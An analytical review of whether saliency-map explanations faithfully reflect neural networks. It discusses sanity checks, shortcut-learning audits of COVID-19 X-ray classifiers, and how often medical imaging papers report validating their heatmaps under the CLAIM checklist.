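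*Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification* (2026), a more recent experiment with OCT scans, was more careful about its conclusions. An eye doctor and an AI specialist first judged 100 heatmaps per method and narrowed the methods to three. Then 21 specialists rated how well the highlighted regions agreed with the network's diagnosis. A new method called TRAST was rated highest, followed by Grad-CAM++. The paper states that the ratings reflect clinical plausibility rather than direct interpretability of the model. This counts as a correction under the definition used here because it claims less for the maps. But hospitals using the framework would still choose heatmaps by their appearance, and could select a method that failed the sanity checks.

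### The case against relying on explanations

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam criticized the use of explanations in patient care. They argued that a heatmap shows which part of an image mattered but not what in that part mattered. If the map for a pneumonia prediction is red over the lower left lung, the network may have responded to an infection there, to the edge of the heart or to some quirk in the image's texture. The doctor has to guess which, and will tend to assume it was the feature a doctor would have relied on.

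"The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care" (2021) concluded that current explanations can't reassure anyone about a decision for an individual patient. It recommended that doctors and regulators rely instead on thorough validation, which tests how well the system works on many patients in different places. They already accept this standard for some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands.

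This argument applies even to a perfectly faithful map, so a better saliency method wouldn't resolve it. Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the research by Saporta and colleagues, reached a similar view from the localization results. In a statement that AuntMinnie quoted, he called saliency maps "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

The best reply is that validation can also miss flaws in a model. If data from two hospitals contain the same shortcut, a network that relies on it will pass a test at both. For this reason, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee concluded in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that explanations should be a prerequisite for clinical deployment.

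*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) supports this position with a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from hospital records. A closer look showed that a priest's visit strongly predicted death. This predictor may work well in every hospital where priests visit the dying, so validation might never reveal the problem. But if a hospital changed its visiting practices, the model's predictions could go wrong and doctors might act too late.

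Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate auditing a model from judging a single diagnosis. The priest finding was about the whole model and came from people checking it, while Ghassemi and colleagues were mainly concerned with a doctor using one heatmap to decide whether to believe one diagnosis. It is consistent to want saliency maps in the audit but not on the doctor's screen, though they help the auditor only if they can reveal a shortcut.

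### Where saliency maps enter an audit

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu and colleagues, 2022) sets out one procedure, in which auditors describe what the system is for, list the ways it could fail and how much harm each failure would do, and then look for those failures. They examine individual errors, compare results between groups of patients, and test the system with deliberately difficult inputs. Saliency maps are best suited to examining errors. If a network misses pneumonia in 20 patients and the maps for most of them highlight a pacemaker, the auditors can guess that pacemakers contribute to the misses and test that guess.

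*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (2025) gives more specific advice on using explanations to find errors. It recommends sorting cases into true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives, then calculating how often each feature is among the main contributors in each group. A feature that matters mostly in the false positives may be causing them. It also warns that the same features can dominate both correct and incorrect predictions, so a difference in averages may not explain any particular error.

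It also suggests looking for bias in explanations of the whole model. If race or age has a disproportionate influence on the output, the model may be treating some patients unfairly, and the auditor can compare this finding with standard fairness measures.

These calculations are easier with hospital records than with images. "Age" means the same thing for every patient, but the pixel in row 100 and column 200 may show a rib in one X-ray and a lung in the next. An auditor would first have to divide each image into anatomical regions, as Sigut and colleagues did with the optic disc. Both kinds of analysis also assume that the explanations are faithful. With guided backpropagation, the maps for correct and incorrect predictions could look alike because the method responds little to the model's decision.

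### The COVID-19 audit

In a 2021 *Nature Machine Intelligence* paper, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reported one of the most thorough published audits of this kind. They trained networks in the same way as then-recent research on detecting COVID-19 and, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*, created and audited hundreds of them.

The training data made shortcuts easy to learn. The 408 COVID-19 X-rays came from a public collection drawn from scientific publications and websites, while the 112,120 negative X-rays came from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the left and right markers, would predict the label perfectly.

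Before using saliency maps, the researchers looked for innocent explanations of the networks' much poorer results on outside X-rays, which came from Spain. Simpler networks did no better. Results also didn't improve when the researchers counted as positive only the Spanish X-rays on which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so a difference in how the two collections defined the disease couldn't explain the drop. The most likely remaining explanation was that the networks relied on features of the X-rays' source.

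They turned to saliency maps to find out which features. They used expected gradients, a relative of integrated gradients that replaces the single baseline image with many:

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here $\phi_i(x)$ is the score of pixel $i$ in the X-ray $x$, $f$ is the network's output, $D$ is the set of COVID-negative training X-rays, and $x'$ is an X-ray drawn from $D$. The number $\alpha$ sets a random point between $x'$ and $x$. The map therefore explains why the output for this X-ray differs from the output for typical negative ones.

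Besides side markers and image edges, the maps highlighted printed arrows and the diaphragm. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee justified their method by its mathematical guarantees and cited Arun and colleagues' critique of saliency maps. But expected gradients multiplies each gradient by the difference between two images. Because a bright marker differs a lot from the dark background in most other X-rays, it could get a high score even if the network responded to it only moderately, so the maps alone would have been weak evidence.

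Two further methods made the case much stronger. The researchers trained generative networks to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and the reverse. The networks changed the lungs, as they should, but also repeatedly added or removed side markers and changed the brightness at the image borders. The altered X-rays reliably changed the original classifiers' predictions.

Finally, they edited X-rays by hand. They swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray and recorded the change in the predicted log odds of COVID-19. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. In another negative X-ray, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tend to appear in positive images.

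| Edit | Change in log odds | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Marker from the negative X-ray placed on the positive one | −5.63 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Marker from the positive X-ray placed on the negative one | +13.85 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders moved to the top corners | +6.57 | 4 of 1,000 |

The last column follows from the reported *p*-values. Each *p*-value is $(r+1)/(n+1)$, where $r$ is the number of random patches with a larger effect and $n$ is 1,000, so a *p*-value of 0.005 means that $r$ was 4.

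An increase of 13.85 in the log odds multiplies the odds by about a million, so a small letter could take the network from near certainty that a patient was healthy to near certainty that the patient had COVID-19. These numbers come from one pair of X-rays and one shifted image, so they don't show how large the effect was on average. They do show that the markers and shoulder position could change the output, which would be true even if every saliency map in the paper were unfaithful.

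The maps narrowed the search from the thousands of places a researcher could edit in an X-ray to a few worth trying. This modest role suits a method whose faithfulness is uncertain, because a map that highlights the wrong place wastes only one experiment.

The audit also found shortcuts that may still work at another hospital. Networks could recognize a patient's sex in X-rays from new sources, and whether the beam had entered from the front or the back. If men are more often positive in both the original and new collections, a network can score well in both by recognizing men. A heatmap would do little to reveal this shortcut, because a viewer would be unlikely to connect a red patch over the chest with the patient's sex.

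Later researchers have sometimes used saliency maps without the experiments that accompanied them in the original audit. *"KAIZEN" method realizing implementation of deep-learning models for COVID-19 CT diagnosis* (2024) cites DeGrave, Janizek and Lee to support the point that external data are not enough, then checks its own models with the plain gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues. The maps highlighted hazy patches and nodules in the lungs, which is reassuring, but not fluid around the lungs or dense areas near the back. Following the original audit would have meant next editing those features to see whether the models' output changed.

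### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The COVID-19 auditors knew roughly what to look for, because earlier researchers had found pneumonia networks using text on X-rays. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps reveal a shortcut that the researchers already know about. In a 2022 paper, they examined whether the maps also help an auditor who doesn't already suspect a particular shortcut.

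In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues placed every bird in a set of photographs in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network classified 97% of empty backgrounds correctly, so it had clearly learned the easy shortcut of using the background. Most saliency methods highlighted the background. In a separate experiment, the researchers mislabeled 10% of the training images. The saliency maps did not help identify the mislabeled images, because the map for a mislabeled image looked much like the map for the same image with the right label, with a structural similarity between 0.73 and 0.99.

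Guided backpropagation marked the background about as well as most other methods, even though it failed the test on the upper layers in the same paper. A method can help find one kind of fault and be useless for another, which is a reason to decide what to look for before choosing a saliency method.

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues compared three shortcuts in X-rays: the hospital tag described earlier, a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. The table gives their results for the tag and the blur on hand X-rays, along with the 2020 result for the photographs. All the figures are structural similarities.

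| What the researchers compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map and ideal map, bird and dog backgrounds | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Map and ideal map, hospital tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Map and ideal map, blurred background | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Maps from tag-reliant and clean networks, X-rays without a tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

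All four methods marked the tag fairly well and did badly on the blur. Guided backpropagation was the best on the tag and the worst on the blur. The blur covers a large area and removes edges instead of adding them, which probably makes it hard for a method that favors edges. On knee X-rays, though, guided backpropagation had the highest score for the blur, at 0.31. No method scored above 0.35 for the blur on any of the three datasets.

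The last row simulates an auditor who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at X-rays without one. If the maps from a network that relies on the tag look like those from a clean network, the auditor can't tell from the maps that anything is wrong. Guided backpropagation did worst, with a similarity of 0.75, which is about where high similarity begins in the researchers' guide.

The lower values for the other methods are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that these methods also fail to reveal an unknown tag, but a similarity of 0.37 means that the maps differed a good deal. Gradient maps are noisy, so maps from two clean networks might differ just as much. Comparing separately trained clean networks would have shown how much of the difference was due to the tag. In any case, an auditor usually has only one network, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the X-ray.

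Experiments with people gave similar results. In 2020, 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed recognition software. They saw each network's predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it. One network relied on the backgrounds of the pictures, and its median ratings were 2 with gradient maps, 2 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. Participants often noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some still recommended the network. They rejected networks with other faults more firmly, mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong.

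The 2022 experiment had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The researchers warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. They also tested two other kinds of explanation. One, TCAV, measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept, such as "hospital tag", that the user defines with example images. The other lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median ratings for networks that relied on a shortcut, so lower is better.

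| Explanation | Participants without a warning | Participants with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None, predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

SmoothGrad made people more cautious, as the median rating fell from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a neutral audit result would not keep a faulty network out of a hospital. Only the participants who had a warning and used TCAV clearly rejected the faulty networks. TCAV is limited, though, because the user must think of a concept before testing it.

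*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It also compares explanations from networks with and without a shortcut, and offers a score that works for different kinds of explanation. The two positions are compatible if the maps contain traces of the shortcut that a person wouldn't notice. But to use those traces, an auditor would need a network without the shortcut for comparison, and training one would require already knowing a lot about the shortcut.

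Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing images based on the suspected problem. An auditor who suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag should make maps for X-rays that have the tag, and for the diagnosis that the tag might predict. The auditor can then run the researchers' own check, which is to add the tag to other X-rays and count how many predictions change. This check also works for a blur that the maps mostly miss.

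## What peer review and reporting standards asked for

Most readers of a paper can't repeat an audit like the one on COVID-19 networks, so they depend on what the authors tested, which depends partly on what reviewers and editors demand before publication. Since 2018, the model randomization test has become common in papers on new saliency methods, though sometimes in a very weak form. In medical imaging, a popular reporting checklist has included a question about validating saliency maps since 2020, but few journals require authors to complete the checklist.

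### Untested claims about game-playing agents

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) counted how often researchers tested the conclusions they drew from saliency maps. They studied deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network (the agent) learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards, for example in a video game. Among 90 papers, they found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behavior. Those 11 made 46 claims.

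| Type of saliency map | Claims | Claims that explain behavior | Claims with further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Blurring a region | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Masking an object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

Only three of the claims (7%) came with any evidence beyond the original maps. For one, that evidence was more saliency maps from other runs of the game. For the other two, the researchers changed the image and checked how the agent responded.

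Atrey and colleagues ran such a test on Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. They examined a popular explanation of how agents play it, which is that they learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. A saliency map that is bright around the tunnel seems to confirm this. But when the researchers mirrored the bricks, moving the tunnel to the other side, the bright area did not reappear around it in the same way, even when they mirrored the ball and paddle too. The agent may still have aimed at the original tunnel, but the map was poor evidence that it had learned to aim at tunnels in general.

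Atrey and colleagues recommended that researchers state which objects are salient, what the agent has therefore learned to recognize, and what it does as a result. Others can then test the claim by changing the game. One claim they surveyed was that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy. This is hard to test because nobody had defined what "mistaken" means for a neural network.

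The survey quotes claims from papers published between 2016 and 2019, so it mostly describes habits from before the sanity checks were well known and is best read as a starting point.

In 2023, Meike Nauta and colleagues published a larger review of more than 300 papers that introduced explanation methods at major AI conferences from 2014 to 2020. About one in three papers supported the new method only with selected examples, and about one in five tested it with users. These shares combine all seven years, so they don't show whether practice improved after 2018. About two thirds of the papers offered something beyond examples, compared with 7% of the claims about game-playing agents. This suggests that people who invent explanation methods evaluate them more often than people who use them.

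Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, tried to explain why so much went untested. They argued that a striking picture makes people feel they understand, whether or not it is accurate, and that researchers who judge pictures by eye can see whatever they already believe. Gradient-based maps tend to emphasize edges, which also draw people's eyes. In their words, the methods gave "the answer we wanted to hear regardless of whether or not it was true".

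They overstated the 2018 result somewhat by writing that many methods produced nearly identical maps after randomization, when only guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM clearly failed. Their main recommendation, that researchers turn what they see in a map into a falsifiable hypothesis, doesn't depend on that claim. They did not object to testing the hypothesis by other means.

If a heatmap highlights a cat's ears, the hypothesis could be that the network recognizes cats by their ears. To test this, a researcher could cover the ears in 100 photographs and, for comparison, cover same-sized patches elsewhere on the cat. If the "cat" score falls equally in both cases, the hypothesis is wrong, even if the heatmap looked convincing.

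Leavitt and Morcos also wanted experiments with people, since saliency maps are supposed to help people understand a network. They cited one experiment in which saliency maps did not help participants predict a network's answers to questions about images, and another in which the maps helped only slightly with predicting a network's output for new images.

### The randomization test as a routine figure

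Inventors of saliency methods had good reason to adopt the model randomization test, because it needs no expert annotations or retraining and fits in one figure. *SUNY* (Xuan, Deng and colleagues, 2023) shows how small a part of the evaluation the test can become.

SUNY makes two heatmaps for each prediction. One shows the necessary parts of the image, whose removal lowers the network's confidence, and the other shows the sufficient parts, which keep the confidence high on their own. In a photograph of a dog sled, SUNY marked the sled as necessary and the dog as sufficient. Xuan and colleagues compared SUNY with seven other methods on three networks, using the correctly classified images from two validation sets that together contain about 56,000 photographs.

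The SUNY paper's sanity check used one photograph and one network, VGG-16. The researchers randomized the network's weights from the top layer down, printed the resulting maps and concluded from the visible changes that SUNY had passed. They gave no similarity score or threshold for passing, and they didn't show how any other method behaved under the same randomization.

The deletion test in the same paper is much more informative because SUNY could score worse than other methods on it, and sometimes did. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, SUNY came second to an older method called RISE, which scored 0.130, while the two versions of SUNY scored 0.132 and 0.143 (lower is better). The sanity check shows only that the maps for one photograph changed.

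Xuan and colleagues ran only the model randomization test, which SUNY was also likely to pass. Like Grad-CAM, SUNY adds up feature maps from the last convolutional layer. Randomizing that layer changes the feature maps, so the heatmap will almost certainly change too, even if the rule for weighting the maps is poor. The label randomization test would have been harder. Score-CAM, a similar method that SUNY was designed to improve on, passed the model test on glaucoma photographs but did badly when Sigut and colleagues shuffled the labels.

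They may not have picked an easy test on purpose. The model randomization test is better known than label randomization, which requires training a network again and takes a lot of compute on ImageNet. But the test that needs less compute is also the one that this family of methods tends to pass, so choosing it was both convenient and in their interest.

Other researchers have published less flattering results, so the test is not always a formality, even in papers that propose something new. The maps were almost unchanged in *Hidden Monotonicity* and, for one randomized layer, in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*.

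No one can tell from published results how often authors leave out a failed sanity check. Suppose 20 teams each invent a saliency method and ten of the methods fail the test. If those ten teams abandon their methods, the journals contain ten methods, all reported as passing, and the test has worked. If the ten teams instead publish without mentioning the test, the journals contain 20 methods, but still only ten reported passes and no reported failures. To tell the two situations apart, someone would have to run the test on methods whose inventors didn't report it.

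Authors could make the routine figure more useful by running guided backpropagation on the same network and images as a control. If it also passes, the setup is probably too lenient, or the network is one of those on which guided backpropagation responds to the weights. Either way, the new method's pass would be weaker evidence in its favor. Guided backpropagation passed in Arun and colleagues' chest X-ray study.

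Researchers also use the 2018 failures to argue for new methods. In *Rethinking interpretation*, Akhtar and Jalwana (2023) list failed sanity checks among the known problems of methods based on backpropagation, a group in which they include Grad-CAM and plain gradients, although both passed the checks. They use the failures to support a different kind of map, which shows what a network associates with a category in general instead of explaining one image.

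Akhtar and Jalwana argue partly from a thought experiment about a panda on a chair and a queen on a throne. If the silhouettes are similar, a saliency method may produce similar maps even though the network processes the images very differently. They take this as a sign that the map depends only weakly on the network. But a network that relies on the whole figure in both images should also get similar maps, so the similarity alone doesn't show that anything is wrong.

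*Beyond Faithfulness* (2022) argues that faithfulness is "not a productive goal" for saliency methods, since different methods work differently and can give different explanations of the same prediction. That is a reasonable argument for choosing a method to suit the task, but it doesn't help authors who present a heatmap as proof that their network relies on the lungs, because they are making a claim about the network that can be false.

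### Room for refutations

Machine learning conferences have standard questions for authors, but none about whether an explanation was tested. The NeurIPS paper checklist, for example, covers topics such as limitations, error bars, code and computing resources, but has no item on testing explanations. Individual reviewers decide whether to ask about it.

In 2025, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that machine learning conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. They argued that conferences inevitably accept some misleading or mistaken papers and have no reliable process for correcting them. A separate track would give critics a respected place to publish, and its reviewers would judge whether a critique is correct rather than whether it is novel. The proposal included a sample critique of a paper that ICLR, a leading conference, had selected for an oral presentation that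 year.

Conferences had already created partial substitutes. In 2022, ICLR began a blog post track where researchers can discuss earlier papers. ICML added a position paper track in 2024, and NeurIPS added one in 2025. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which started in 2018, encourages people to repeat published experiments. These give critics more places to publish, but a blog post or position paper is not the same as a reviewed refutation of a specific result.

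A track for refutations probably wouldn't have changed much for saliency maps. The sanity checks appeared in the main program of NeurIPS, and the reinforcement learning survey appeared at ICLR. Both offered researchers a new test, which made them attractive as ordinary papers. The track would matter more to a critic who finds that a single published heatmap is wrong but has no new method to offer. It would also help if conferences linked each critique to the original paper, since rebuttals in other sciences are cited far less than the papers they criticize.

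Researchers have used random networks as controls for newer tools too, but unevenly. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large collection, in the hope that people can say what each feature means. Researchers at Anthropic included a random control in their 2023 paper on the technique. When the language model's weights were random, many features responded to single words or word fragments, and the researchers couldn't find sensible interpretations for the rest. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues ran the control on a range of larger models and found that automated ratings of how interpretable the features were were about the same for trained and random models. A high rating is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned, which is the same problem that Adebayo and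 colleagues found with guided backpropagation. The result doesn't show that a trained model's features are meaningless, since even a random model passes along a lot of information about its input text.

### The explainability item in CLAIM

The Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (*CLAIM*; Mongan, Moy and Kahn, 2020) lists 42 items for authors and reviewers. It came out in March 2020, only 17 months after the sanity checks and before the first detailed tests of saliency maps on chest X-rays. Item 31 reads: "Methods for explainability or interpretability (e.g., saliency maps), and how they were validated".

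*Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) updates the checklist based on two rounds of surveys, which 72 experts completed. Item 31 in the new version is just "Methods for explainability or interpretability", which drops the earlier mention of saliency maps and the question about validation.

However, the longer instructions that accompany the checklist still include the request. Authors who used an explanation method should report its settings and "describe how these methods were validated in the current study". Writing that Grad-CAM passed the sanity checks in 2018 does not meet this request, because those checks were not done in the current study.

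The 2024 team probably didn't intend to lower the standard when it shortened the wording. It trimmed many items, removing "confidence intervals" from the one on statistical uncertainty, for example. It also discouraged the word "validation" because doctors and engineers use it differently. But an author in a hurry is more likely to read the one-page table than the explanations, and the table no longer contains any hint that a heatmap needs testing.

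Both versions also leave open what counts as validation. Authors could run a randomization test, measure overlap with marked lesions or ask a radiologist whether the maps look sensible. The radiologist would judge plausibility, so a paper could satisfy item 31 without evidence of faithfulness.

The 2024 form is also better because Tejani and colleagues added the options "yes", "no" and "not applicable", and encouraged authors to give page and line numbers for each "yes" and a reason for each "no". A completed copy of the 2020 form from the journal *Acta Orthopaedica* has only an X beside each of the 42 items, so a reader can't tell how the authors validated their explanations or where they describe the validation.

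CLAIM is a reporting standard, so authors can comply by describing a poor test honestly. *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI* (2022) is stricter. It sets five criteria that an explanation method should meet before clinical use, and evaluates 16 heatmap methods against them. Journals that wanted to require good explanations, not just well-described ones, would need similar criteria.

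### How often authors complete the checklist

*Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025) combines earlier reviews in which independent readers scored papers against the 2020 version. Across 421 papers, the median paper reported 68% of the items that applied to it. Item 31 was one of 11 items missing from at least half of the papers to which they applied.

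The true rate of validation is probably lower still, because the analysis counted partly reported items as reported. Item 31 has two parts, so a paper could get full credit for naming Grad-CAM without describing any test of it.

Reporting of item 31 increased with publication year from 1997 to 2024, but the item isn't among those with a clear upward trend after CLAIM appeared in 2020. The long-term rise may therefore have more to do with the spread of saliency maps than with the checklist. Overall compliance was higher in papers published after CLAIM than in earlier ones, but it didn't keep improving from year to year.

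Reviews of single diseases report even lower figures for item 31. In *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours*, Spaanderman, Marzetti and colleagues (2025) found that 12.9% of 325 papers, or about 42, reported the item. But most of the 325 used hand-designed measurements, such as tumor texture. Only 91 used features learned by a neural network, and saliency maps would have been of little use in the others. Even if all 42 reports came from those 91 papers, more than half of the 91 would still not have reported the item.

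Papers can score well on CLAIM overall without reporting an explanation method. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a review of research on inflammation around dental implants, found that papers complied with 73.3% of CLAIM on average, but only one reported an explanation method. Papers that do include heatmaps rarely test them, as the reviews of dental and cancer imaging showed. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* found that only one of eight papers with Grad-CAM maps had compared them with known patterns of the disease.

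Authors also cite CLAIM without filling it in. Kocak, Keles and Akinci D'Antonoli examined 118 papers that cited the checklist and found a completed copy for only 12 (10%). In another 70 (59%), the authors said they had followed it but gave no proof. The researchers checked the completed copies item by item and found that an average of 81% of the authors' claims were correct. A completed checklist is therefore useful but not fully reliable, and authors' statement that they followed CLAIM is weak evidence that they tested their heatmaps.

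Journals rarely require the use of reporting guidelines for artificial intelligence. *Meta-research on reporting guidelines for artificial intelligence* (2024) reports a September 2023 review of the instructions of 98 imaging journals, all in the top half of their field by impact factor.

| Type of guideline | Journals that encourage authors to use one | Journals that require a completed form |
|---|---|---|
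| Specific to AI | 5 | 3 |
| For predictive models, including AI | 30 | 4 |
| For other research, such as clinical trials | 75 | 36 |

The last row shows that more than a third of the journals already required a completed form for other kinds of research, so a general reluctance to require forms doesn't explain the low numbers for AI. Only 16 of the 98 journals had instructions for reviewers. One of these, *European Radiology*, directed reviewers to an AI checklist, mainly to have them check that the authors had supplied the form.

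These figures are three years old, and more journals may have added requirements since the 2024 update. It is also unclear what editors do with a completed form. *Reporting checklists* points out that few journals publish their reviews or the forms, so outsiders can't tell whether leaving item 31 blank has ever delayed a paper.

According to *Transparent reporting is central to reproducible radiological AI research*, researchers often leave reporting until the end of a project, when some details are already lost. A model randomization test is still possible at that stage, but retraining the network on shuffled labels or having radiologists mark lesions may take too long. Authors who first read item 31 on the day they submit will probably choose the answer that takes the least work.

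### Correction or formality

Much of this evidence fits the interpretation that methods researchers corrected course while applied researchers lagged behind. The people who invent saliency methods know the randomization test, and several have run, criticized and improved it. That Hedström and colleagues revised the test suggests that researchers took it seriously. In medical imaging, most authors who publish heatmaps never mention the test.

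But medical imaging was ahead of machine learning on written standards, though it lacked enforcement. In 2020, CLAIM, a checklist written by radiologists, included a question about the validation of saliency maps, while the NeurIPS checklist still has no such question. The best individual work also complicates a simple comparison of the two fields. Valerio and Ticona's tests on cattle photographs were far more demanding than the SUNY paper's test on a single photograph.

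Researchers may instead have adopted the test as a formality. The SUNY figure supports this reading, as does the habit of citing the 2018 failures mainly to introduce a new method. Some authors published unfavorable results, which is evidence against it. No survey has measured how many method papers include the test, how many images they use or how many report a failure, so nobody can say whether researchers typically treat the test as a formality.

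The two readings are compatible, and each is probably partly right. Methods researchers accepted that a saliency map should depend on the network, though many had not checked whether maps did before 2018. They did not agree on how strong the dependence should be, or on what authors should do if it is absent. Without a shared threshold, a reviewer can ask for the figure but has little basis for rejecting it. Similarly, medical editors can use item 31 to ask authors to describe their validation, but they have no agreed standard for judging it.
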